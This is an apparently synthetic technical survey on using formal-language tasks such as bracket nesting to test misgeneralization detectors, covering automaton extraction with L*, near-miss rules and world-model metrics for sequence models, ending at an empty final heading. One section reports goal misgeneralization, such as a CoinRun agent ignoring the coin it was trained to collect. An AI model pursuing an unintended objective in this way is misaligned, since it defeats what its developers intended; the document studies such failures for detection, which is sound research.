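# Synthetic Formal-Language Tasks as Ground Truth for Testing Misgeneralization Detectors

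## Known rules, learned rules and what a detector must do

Synthetic formal-language tasks are artificial problems in which a neural network learns to process strings of symbols that obey an exact rule, for example that every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket. Researchers have long used these tasks to study what kinds of computation a network can carry out, and the tasks can also be used to test misgeneralization detectors. A network misgeneralizes when it performs well on data like its training data but systematically follows a different rule on other inputs, and a detector is any method for revealing this. Because the designers of a formal-language task wrote the rule, they can check a detector's output against it. It is hard to tell whether a detector works on a large language model, because nobody can write down the exact rule that the developers wanted the model to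 learn.

### Languages, automata and networks

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is any set of such strings. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2025) defines a recognizer as a device that takes in a string and either accepts or rejects it. The simplest kind is the finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and starts in one of them. Each symbol moves it to a next state according to a table, and it accepts the string if it finishes in a state that its designer marked as accepting. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognizes it. For example, the binary strings with an odd number of 1s form a regular language, because an automaton can recognize them with just the two states "odd so far" and "even so far".

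The language of correctly nested brackets is called the Dyck language, and Dyck-k is the version with k types of bracket. Let o(j) and c(j) be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols. In Dyck-1, a string of length n is correctly nested if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j. No finite automaton recognizes this language, because any number of brackets may open before the first one closes, and finitely many states cannot record an unlimited count. Capping the nesting depth makes the language regular. For Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of three, an automaton needs one state for each depth from zero to three and one more for strings that have already become invalid.

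The experiments use two kinds of network, recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector of numbers, after each one. It resembles an automaton with a continuous state. A final component turns the last state into "accept" or "reject". The LSTM is a common variant with added components that help it retain information. A transformer processes all positions of the string in parallel, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on and mixes in their information according to those weights.

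### How a perfect score can leave the rule open

Suppose the intended rule accepts only correctly nested brackets, while a cruder rule accepts any string with equally many opening and closing brackets. Of the 16 strings of length 4, six have equal counts: `(())`, `()()`, `())(`, `)(()`, `)()(` and `))((`. Only the first two are correctly nested, so the rules disagree on the other four and agree on the remaining 12 strings.

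| | Length 4 | Length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All strings | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| Equal counts | 6 | 184,756 |
| Correctly nested | 2 | 16,796 |
| Rules disagree | 4 | 167,960 |

Among equal-count strings of length n, the share that is correctly nested is 1/(n/2 + 1), which falls from a third at length 4 to an eleventh at length 20. The two rules therefore disagree on a larger share of these strings as length grows. But if the strings on which they disagree never appear in training or testing, both rules score 100%, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

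Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Counting is a near-miss rule here because it matches the intended rule in-distribution but differs from it out-of-distribution. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed the strings that separate the two rules and trained 270 small transformers, which did not all learn the same rule.

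The training data alone cannot determine which rule a network learns, because any finite training set can be extrapolated to longer strings in infinitely many ways, as Butoi and colleagues point out. An architecture's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these extrapolations and not others, and it can matter a lot. Butoi and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. On a bracket language with two bracket types and a maximum depth of three, simple recurrent networks averaged 95% accuracy, LSTMs 91% and transformers 70%, where guessing would give about 50%.

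### Kinds of near-miss

Counting is a different systematic rule. It is short and covers every string, and anyone who knows it can predict all of the network's mistakes. The string `)(` is enough to tell it apart from nesting.

A network can also follow the right rule up to some depth or length and fail beyond it. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted finite automata from recurrent networks that had learned a bracket language. Each automaton matched the language only up to some nesting depth, at most eight. A network that behaved like one of these automata would pass every test in which the brackets nest no deeper than that automaton's limit.

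In other cases the network learns roughly the right rule, with odd exceptions. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings but accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. No simple alternative rule accounts for a mistake like this, so a search for one would probably find nothing.

A model may also learn a dormant heuristic, a crude shortcut that it applies only to unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) strings. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, some of the single-layer transformers accepted an unfamiliar string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted about half of the negative examples, and these models were at least 99% accurate there. Such a model's answers on familiar strings therefore don't show how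 it will treat unfamiliar ones.

Rare, sporadic errors are harder to classify. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained networks on strings of instructions to write, read or ignore a single bit. At each "read", the network must produce the bit most recently written. Transformers could appear perfect on new strings from the training distribution, but they made scattered mistakes when the share of "ignore" instructions was unusually high or low. The error rate varied between training runs and over the course of a single run. LSTMs made no errors in any of 100 runs. The transformers probably did not have a wrong rule in any useful sense, and such errors are misgeneralization only if they follow some pattern.

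### Rules and goals

The AI safety literature has mostly discussed a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong objective. The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

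Goal misgeneralization differs from a plain loss of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that navigates a landscape of coloured spheres. When they turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of capability. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner and collected penalties, which is goal misgeneralization.

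Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization differ in how they identify the goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how well two weighted mixtures of policies explain the agent's behaviour in the new environment. The policies in one mixture each pursue some reward function, and those in the other have no goal. The agent goal-misgeneralizes if its reward is low and the goal-directed mixture gives its behaviour the higher probability. Shah and colleagues' definition is not restricted to reinforcement learning. It applies when a system's behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal, even though the system could achieve the intended one there, if necessary after a little tuning. The system does not have to represent a goal internally.

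*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition that makes the role of the training data explicit. Let U be the training objective and V some other objective. The training environment is ambiguous between them if U and V have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. An agent goal-misgeneralizes if it is optimal for U on the training distributions, but on new ones is optimal for V and does very badly by U. The paper proves that if the environment is ambiguous and V diverges substantially from U, a training method that may output any agent optimal in training may output one that misgeneralizes. This generalizes the bracket example. The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible but not how often it occurs, since actual training methods favour some solutions over others.

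A string classifier has a rule but no goal. It returns one answer per string and takes no further action, so it has no separate skill that could survive and serve the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues note that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues do extend the term "goal" to image classifiers. They describe a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. In that sense, a counting network would have the goal of detecting equal counts, but "goal" would mean no more than "rule". Like CoinRun, the bracket experiments use ambiguous training data. They can show whether a detector finds wrong rules, but not whether it would find wrong goals.

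Separating strings have a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides game levels into those that distinguish the intended reward from a proxy and those that do not. The risk of misgeneralization is greatest when distinguishing levels are very rare in training and very common in deployment. Even a few in training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

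### How the data are built

Researchers train networks on formal languages in several ways, and the choice affects which near-misses are possible. In recognition, the network classifies a whole string as inside or outside the language. In next-symbol prediction, it predicts which symbols could legally come next at each position. After `([` in Dyck-2, for example, either type of bracket may open and `]` may close, but `)` may not. In language modelling, the network learns a probability for each possible next symbol from correct strings alone. Butoi and colleagues argue for recognition, because formal language theory is about recognizers. They found that adding either of the other two tasks to training had no consistent effect on accuracy.

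The choice of task, though, matters a good deal for ambiguity between rules. In recognition, the counting and nesting rules give identical labels once the strings that distinguish them are removed from the training data. In next-symbol prediction, the labels differ even if every training string is correctly nested. After `()`, the nesting rule forbids a closing bracket, but the counting rule allows one because a later opening bracket could restore the balance. The labels at each position therefore carry information about strings that the network never sees.

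Recognition has its own difficulty, which is that it needs negative examples. *A Noise-tolerant Differentiable Learning Approach for Single Occurrence Regular Expression with Interleaving*, a 2022 paper on learning regular expressions, 

found that neural networks do poorly when they train on positive strings alone, because they tend to accept any string they have not seen. With negative strings added, the networks in that 2022 paper did significantly better. Theory points the same way. A classic result by E. Mark Gold from 1967, which *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) restates, holds that a learner can eventually identify the right language in any countable collection if it receives every possible string with a correct label. The guarantee depends on the separating strings turning up sooner or later. A finite training set without them falls outside it.

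The choice of negative examples determines how hard the task is. Random strings are easy to produce, but most look so unlike the positive examples that a network can reject them without learning the underlying rule. For FLaRe, a benchmark of 18 formal languages, Butoi and colleagues therefore draw half of the negative candidates at random and make the other half by editing positive strings. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol, and most strings receive only a few edits. A membership test then discards any candidate that belongs to the language. On the two languages where they examined the effect of edit distance, transformers struggled most with negatives only one or two edits away from a positive string. *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages, includes test sets made of pairs of strings one edit apart, only one of which is in the language. Networks generally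 do worse on these test sets too.

Harder negatives can make a test less informative. On a test of length-20 strings, half of them correctly nested and half random negatives, the counting rule wrongly accepts about 16% of the negatives and scores about 92%, so the test exposes it. If every negative is instead a single edit away from a correctly nested string, the counting rule rejects them all and scores 100%. An insertion or deletion changes only one of the two bracket counts, and a replacement raises one and lowers the other, so a single edit always leaves them unequal. This second test would be harder for most networks, but it would not detect the counting rule.

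### Four questions for every case

The experiments differ widely in what they demand of a detector. Four questions make them comparable.

1. How do the experimenters know the intended rule? Usually they wrote the membership test themselves. If the training labels fit two rules equally well, however, calling one of them "intended" is a decision by the experimenters, and the network had no way to learn of it.

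2. How did they establish the learned rule? Most often they run the network on separating strings and see which rule its answers match. This is evidence from a finite sample, and a network that rejects a thousand badly nested strings may still fail at greater depth. Extracting an automaton gives a fuller description, but the method of Weiss and colleagues does not guarantee that the automaton and the network agree on every string. Any mistake about the learned rule also distorts the detector's score.

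3. What did the detector have access to? It may use only the network's answers, or also its internal activations and weights. It may see only familiar inputs, or unfamiliar ones as well. Some methods also need a collection of other networks whose learned rules the experimenters have already worked out. A detector with access to the separating strings has an easy job, since it can simply run the network on them.

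4. Did it work without the answer, and without the candidate rules? These are different handicaps. A detector that must decide between counting and nesting faces a choice of two, and anyone who can state both rules can construct `)(` and settle the matter without looking inside the network. A detector that has no list of candidates must first find out that counting is a possibility at all.

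## Automata extracted from recurrent networks that scored 100%

A detector without a list of candidate rules has to describe a network's behaviour from scratch. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to do this for formal languages by extracting automata. They build a finite automaton that accepts and rejects the same strings as the trained network, and read the learned rule off its states and transitions. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata by combining L*, a classic learning algorithm, with access to the network's internal states. They applied the method to recurrent networks with perfect training scores and found that several had not learned the intended rule.

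### The L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher", meaning any source that can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a string and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the algorithm submits an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it accepts exactly the strings in the language or returns a counterexample, a string the automaton misclassifies.

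The algorithm keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a prefix (the part of a string read so far), each column for a possible continuation, and each entry records whether the prefix followed by the continuation belongs to the language. If two prefixes have different rows, some continuation produces a string in the language when added to one prefix but not the other, so the prefixes must lead to different states. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If their rows match, the algorithm treats them as one state until a counterexample shows that they differ.

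*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates the procedure with the language of strings that have an even number of `a`s and an even number of `b`s.

1. The empty string belongs to the language, while `a` does not, so the algorithm creates one state for each. The strings `b`, `aa` and `ab` bring no new kind of row, and the algorithm proposes an automaton with two states.
2. This automaton wrongly rejects `bb`. When the teacher returns that string, the algorithm adds the continuation `b` as a column. The prefixes `a` and `b` now have different rows, because `bb` is in the language and `ab` is not, so `b` gets its own state.
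3. The new automaton wrongly accepts `aba`. The algorithm adds the continuation `a`, which separates the prefixes `a` and `ab`. With a fourth state for `ab`, the automaton is correct.

| Prefix | No continuation | Followed by `b` | Followed by `a` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | in | out | out |
| `a` | out | out | in |
| `b` | out | in | out |
| `ab` | out | out | out |

If the language is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, L* returns the smallest correct automaton. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. The queries make this possible, since finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, as Gold proved in 1978.

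### A network as the teacher

A trained network can answer membership queries directly, since it classifies any string. Equivalence queries are difficult because there are infinitely many strings and the network's state is a vector of real numbers rather than one of a few labelled states.

Weiss and colleagues approximate the missing answer. They divide the space of state vectors into cells and treat each cell as one state of a second automaton. To find out where a symbol leads from a given cell, their program runs the network from the first vector it found there. The whole space starts as a single cell. The program explores this second automaton and the one proposed by L* in parallel, from short strings to longer ones, and looks for conflicts.

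Suppose that L* has proposed an automaton for brackets nested no deeper than one level. The strings `(` and `(()` both leave one bracket open, so the network may well put them in the same cell. The proposed automaton sends them to different states because it rejects every string that starts with `(()`. One of the two automata must be wrong. The continuation `)` separates the two states, so the program runs the network on `()` and `(())`. If the network accepts both, the proposal is wrong, and the program returns `(())` to L* as a counterexample. If the network accepts only `()`, the cell was too coarse. The program splits it by fitting a boundary between the network's state vectors for `(` and `(()`, then restarts the comparison.

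Every counterexample is real, because the program checks it on the network. L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require one, so the extracted automaton is never more complicated than the network's behaviour. Earlier methods, which fixed the cells in advance, did not guarantee this. Omlin and Giles's method, for example, divides every dimension of the state space into equal intervals. On networks trained on ten-state languages, it often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing.

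### The bracket networks

For their main test, Weiss and colleagues used correctly nested brackets with the 26 lower-case letters scattered among them, an alphabet of 28 symbols. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, a similar but simpler recurrent network, on about 44,600 strings each. The brackets nested up to 11 deep, and the negative examples were made by slightly altering positive ones. Both networks classified every training string correctly.

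No finite automaton recognizes this language, so on a network that had learned it perfectly, L* would never finish and would keep proposing automata for greater depths. Both networks behaved this way at first. After a flawed first proposal, each counterexample was a more deeply nested string, such as `(())` and then `((()))`, and raised the depth of the extracted automaton by one.

For comparison, the researchers also ran L* with a simpler search that drew up to 1,000 random strings of each length. Each extraction had a 400-second time limit.

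| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| GRU: greatest depth extracted | 8 | 2 |
| GRU: agreement with network on training strings | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| LSTM: greatest depth extracted | 8 | 3 |
| LSTM: agreement with network on training strings | 99.98% | 94.19% |

Random search fails here because nested brackets are rare among random strings. There are 614,656 strings of length four over this alphabet, so a batch of 1,000 has about a 0.16% chance of including `(())`. The random search on the GRU took 33 seconds to find `(()i)ma` and then found nothing more.

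Once the GRU's automaton had reached depth eight, the guided search found a deeply nested string that the network accepts even though its brackets do not balance. The nine searches up to that point took 42 seconds in total. The next automaton resembled one for nested brackets but no longer matched the language to any fixed depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the GRU had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data. This is plausible, since few random peculiarities would average out among the deepest strings, but they report no separate test of it.

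The LSTM produced no such string. Its last counterexample was correctly nested, and L* ran out of time while incorporating it into the automaton. The training strings went to depth 11, so the extraction stopped before it had covered all the depths seen in training. The depth limit of eight is therefore a limit of the extraction and not necessarily of the network.

### When the network refutes the intended rule

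A counterexample shows only that the network and the proposed automaton disagree, and the network may be right. For the email network from the previous section, the search generated seven counterexamples. The network accepted three of them, `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, which are not email addresses. It correctly rejected the other four, such as `@@y.net`, which the proposed automaton had accepted.

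Extraction therefore works without the intended rule, but someone still has to judge the strings it finds. This is easy for email addresses, and the judge does not need to guess beforehand what the network does wrong. The search found `25.net` in under two seconds, whereas random search found no mistake in 400 seconds. Neither search produced a usable description of the learned rule. After three minutes, L* had constructed a 134-state automaton whose agreement with the network on the training strings was close to chance.

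In a less well-known experiment in the same paper, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. The network scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within ten seconds, L* proposed the intended seven-state automaton. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepts `aca11`, which lacks the digits 2 to 5.

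More mistakes followed quickly, including `blw11` after half a second. The network rejected some very similar strings, such as `bzm11`, so the errors do not follow an obvious rule. The extraction ended with a 118-state automaton. Both this automaton and the seven-state one agreed with the network on every training string, although they describe different languages. Anyone who stopped the search after a minute would have concluded that the network had learned the right rule.

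In a third case the mistakes had more in common. A GRU trained on simple JSON lists also had perfect training and test scores, but it accepted unfinished lists such as `[S,,` and `[0,F`, where the letters and the 0 stand for types of list item. A person who saw several of these might guess that the network does not reliably check for the closing bracket, and could then test that guess directly.

### How far random testing goes

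Random testing does well on small languages. The Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark from 1982, are seven languages over the symbols 0 and 1, and none needs more than five states. One of them is the even-numbers language above with different symbols. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton for each of the seven in under two seconds. In a 2022 extended version of the paper, they report that random search also recovered all seven, in about ten seconds each.

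If a network errs on a fraction p of the strings from some source, n independent strings all miss the errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this must be at most 0.05, so random testing needs about 3/p strings. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 strings to detect. A clean test on 2,000 strings, like the email network's, rules out only error rates above about 0.15%.

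The calculation also applies only to strings from the same source as the test strings. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Gorman and Sproat, whose network made no errors on 2.2 million development examples but made some on a separate test of 240,000. If both sets had been independent samples from one source, even one error on the second would have been unlikely after none on the first. The two sets probably came from different sources, or tuning had fitted the network to the first.

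Random testing can still give L* a formal guarantee. Mayr and Yovine took this approach in 2018, using "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory. The user chooses a tolerable error rate ε and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it. A standard scheme accepts the k-th proposed automaton if it agrees with the network on (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k ln 2) random strings. An automaton with an error rate above ε then passes round k with probability at most δ/2ᵏ, so the total risk over all rounds is at most δ. With ε = 1/10,000 and δ = 5%, the first proposal must be tested on about 37,000 strings and the tenth on about 99,000.

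This method needs no access to the network's internals and works on any architecture. But "error" here means disagreement between the automaton and the network on strings from the chosen source. With uniformly random strings over the 28-symbol alphabet, an automaton could satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong about almost all deeply nested brackets.

### What agreement and time-outs mean

The guided search gives no such guarantee, even when its two automata agree. In one run by Weiss and colleagues, it accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The risk of accepting a wrong automaton is greatest at the start, when there are few cells, so the search begins with a few test strings and makes its first split along ten dimensions at once. When Weiss and colleagues removed these measures, the search usually accepted the first proposal, and average agreement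 with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%.

A better search could not remove the problem entirely. With unlimited numerical precision, a recurrent network can simulate any computer program, as Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s. A network could therefore advance a program with each symbol it reads and accept once the program has halted. Checking whether this network is equivalent to an automaton that rejects every string amounts to checking whether the program never halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Real networks have finite precision, so in principle one could check all their states. But the bracket GRU's state consists of 100 numbers, which at 32 bits each allow up to 2³²⁰⁰ combinations.

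There may be no correct automaton to extract. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a network trained on a regular language need not compute a regular language, even if it generalizes well. Extraction from such a network can only produce approximations.

In practice, extraction from a badly trained network usually ends in a time-out and a large automaton. The large size is informative when the intended rule is simple. If a seven-state language yields 118 states, we can tell that the network's behaviour is more complicated than intended, even without a candidate rule. However, the size is a poor guide to how often the network errs, because L* does not tolerate noise and must account for every exception. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata with 11, 11 and 155 states from three GRUs, each trained on a ten-state language.

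When Weiss and colleagues raised the time limit for extraction from 50 to 1,000 seconds on a set of imperfectly trained networks, agreement improved only slightly. Their equivalence searches took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but updating the L* table after a single counterexample could take more than five minutes. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), who extracted models from recurrent networks and transformers for a competition, also used KV, an alternative to L*. KV needs one round for each state of the automaton, so they could stop it early when a network's behaviour was not regular.

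### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no state that it updates symbol by symbol, so it is not obvious what to divide into cells. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) used the activations just before the transformer's output step to extract Moore machines, which are automata whose states can carry labels other than "accept" or "reject". Zhang, Wei and Sun had trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer that same year, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that such an automaton reflects the recurrent network's states, not the transformer's.

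The transformers had a single layer and learned to predict the intended automaton's state after each symbol. The training strings had length 32 and the test strings length 100. With three transformers for each of seven small languages, extraction returned the intended automaton in 19 of 21 runs, usually in a fraction of a second.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the extraction missed misgeneralization in two of three runs on one of the languages, parity (strings with an odd number of 1s). The parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and did no better than chance near the end of the test strings, but the extraction returned the correct parity machine in those two runs. The search begins with short strings, which these transformers got right, and it stopped before reaching the longer ones on which they failed.

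Another version of the paper describes a subtler failure in a transformer trained on the language "Ones", which contains only strings without a 0. The transformer was almost perfect on random test strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and extraction gave the correct two-state machine. But on a string with one 0 followed only by 1s, its output was wrong from the 54th position. In a one-layer transformer of this kind, the influence of any one symbol shrinks as the string grows, and the 1s eventually outweighed the 0. Random strings almost never contain so many 1s in a row. Adriaensen and Maene found the failure by asking which symbol determines the state of the extracted machine and how the transformer could lose that information.

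Extraction did reveal a wrong rule in transformers trained only on positive examples. Many automata have a "garbage state" for strings that no continuation can make valid. Positive examples never reach this state, and the transformers did not learn it. For Ones, the extracted machine accepted every string. It agreed with the transformer on all test strings, but the transformer's accuracy on the intended language was 0% near the end of those strings.

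A common metric, "sequence accuracy", can hide this failure. It counts a string as rejected once the network marks any symbol as illegal, regardless of its later predictions. A network can therefore score 100% without having learned what happens after an illegal symbol. How serious this is depends on the use, since the network classifies the whole string correctly but may mislabel every symbol after the first violation.

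### Larger alphabets and language models

Recent work has mostly tried to extend extraction to settings where L* is impractical. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud keep L* but divide the state space of recurrent networks with hyperplanes. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle very large or infinite alphabets, such as sensor readings. Their method is passive, so it learns from recorded runs of the network and makes no queries. It cannot search for a string like `aca11`, and can find unusual behaviour only if the recordings already contain it.

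Language models assign probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings, so Weiss and colleagues turned recurrent language models into classifiers. A string counted as accepted only if the model gave every symbol in it, and the end of the string, at least some minimum probability. On the language of n `a`s followed by n `b`s, the extracted automata were correct up to n = 20. But the set of accepted strings changes with the minimum probability, so the extracted rule depends partly on the value the researchers chose.

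Weighted automata avoid the threshold by assigning a number to each string. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the first formal reduction from decoder-only transformers, the type behind most large language models, to weighted automata. The paper does not yet test the method on real transformers because doing so would take too much computation.

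## Testing whether a sequence model keeps track of the true state

Automaton extraction describes a network without using the intended rule. An evaluator who has the true automaton can run a narrower test of whether the network treats two strings alike exactly when they lead to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces metrics based on this test for generative sequence models, which predict the next symbol, or token. The term "world model" often refers to what such a model has learned about the source of its data, which here is a finite automaton, such as a street map or the rules of a board game.

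### Why legal next moves are not enough

The usual test is to give the model a valid sequence and check whether its most probable next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right after every valid sequence has recovered the whole automaton, but being nearly right guarantees much less.

Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if the column still has room. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 regardless of the board predicts only legal moves whenever no column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 disks, it can contain any number from 0 to 1,000, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of all states.

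By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when its strings fall into finitely many classes, where strings in the same class have the same valid continuations. The smallest automaton for the language has one state per class. L* uses this idea to tell states apart. Two states may be separated only by a long continuation, which a test that looks one token ahead will miss.

### Boundaries between states

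For example, in a language of bracket strings with a maximum depth of three, a string can be defined as valid if it has broken no rule, even if some brackets are still open. Either bracket may come next at both depth one and depth two, so checking which single tokens are valid does not distinguish these states. Checking the continuation `))` does, because it is valid at depth two but not at depth one.

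The interior of two states is the set of continuations that are valid from both. The boundary of state q₁ against state q₂ is the set of continuations that are valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂, and whose shorter prefixes all lie in the interior. For depth two against depth one, `)` is in the interior and `))` is on the boundary. The string `))(` is not on the boundary, because its first two symbols already separate the states. Separating two states can take a long continuation. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of length 29 that fail to tell the boards apart.

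The continuations a model accepts define its own boundaries between states. Let the strings s₁ and s₂ lead to the states q₁ and q₂. As in extraction from language models, the model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above some threshold ε.

- Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂.
- Boundary precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂.

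A model that accepts `))` after both `((` and `(` loses recall. If it accepts `()` after `((` but not after `(`, it may lose precision, since `()` is valid after both. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts every continuation after every string, so its recall is zero for every pair of different states.

The distinction metrics average precision and recall over pairs of different states. The compression metric takes two strings that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so any continuation that the model accepts after only one of the strings is an error. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the model after the first string and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 1 if all 30 pass and 0 otherwise. Neither type of metric is enough alone. For example, the Connect-4 model would get a perfect compression score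 because it treats all boards alike.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They generated three sets of routes:

- 2.9 million shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides
- 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which allow for random simulated traffic
- 91 million random walks.

Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and then the turns as compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination. Transformers were trained from scratch on each set, and the one with the best held-out performance was analysed.

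The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin–destination pairs. All three models almost always predicted a legal turn. A linear probe trained to read the current intersection from the last layer's activations was also right at least 91% of the time. The new metrics led to a different conclusion from these tests.

| Training routes | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
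|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. At a detour probability of 10%, the share of valid routes fell from 0.99 to 0.08 for the shortest-path model and from 0.96 to 0.03 for the noisy one. The random-walk model still scored 1.00 and dropped to 0.74 only when detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Compression precision ranks the three models in the same order as this test does.

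The low distinction recall of the two shortest-path models is harder to interpret. Efficient routes contain few pointless turns, so a model that imitates them well gives such turns a low probability, and the metrics count a legal turn below the threshold as rejected. Even a perfect route planner with a complete street map would lose recall this way. The experimenters chose "any legal street" as the intended rule, but shortest paths alone do not convey it. The detour test avoids this problem because a model fails it only by producing an invalid route.

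Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk model's map contained many impossible streets, some of which would need flyovers. As a control, they corrupted random turns in correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the resulting map had far fewer false streets. Errors scattered evenly across the routes therefore can't explain the model's map, but the model could still have a correct internal map that it misreads under particular conditions.

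### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers for the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two look similar on the next-token test and the state probe. The synthetic-game model scored 0.98 for compression precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's moves, 97% of the synthetic-game model's games remained valid, compared with 5% of the championship model's. The caution about efficient routes also applies to the championship model's recall, because strong players avoid many legal moves, but the illegal moves it made after these replacements are real failures.

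They also gave seating puzzles to eight language models from 2023 and 2024. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C" narrow down the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain. The researchers didn't have access to token probabilities, so they asked the models whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21. This means it usually gave conflicting answers after two sets of statements that left the same arrangements open. The highest compression precision was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57. These models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

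### The true automaton and the threshold

All these metrics require the evaluator to know which strings lead to the same state, and distinction also requires knowing which continuations are valid from each state. An evaluator can therefore use them to test a model against a known rule, but not to discover what rule a model should have learned. Compression requires less knowledge than distinction because pairs of strings known to lead to the same state are enough to reveal an inconsistency.

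The threshold ε is a second requirement, and the scores depend on it heavily. For the random-walk taxi model, Vafa and colleagues report the following in a smaller run:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold gives a perfect score on both, which supports their conclusion that the model has not fully recovered the map. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the model comes much closer than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

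The scoring is also strict. Suppose each continuation has 50 tokens, so a pair must pass 1,500 checks, and each check fails independently with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The pair then passes about 47% of the time. A compression score near 0.5 can therefore occur even with agreement on more than 99.9% of tokens. The random-walk model scored 100% when the researchers looked only one token ahead.

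### A faithful map and wrong turns

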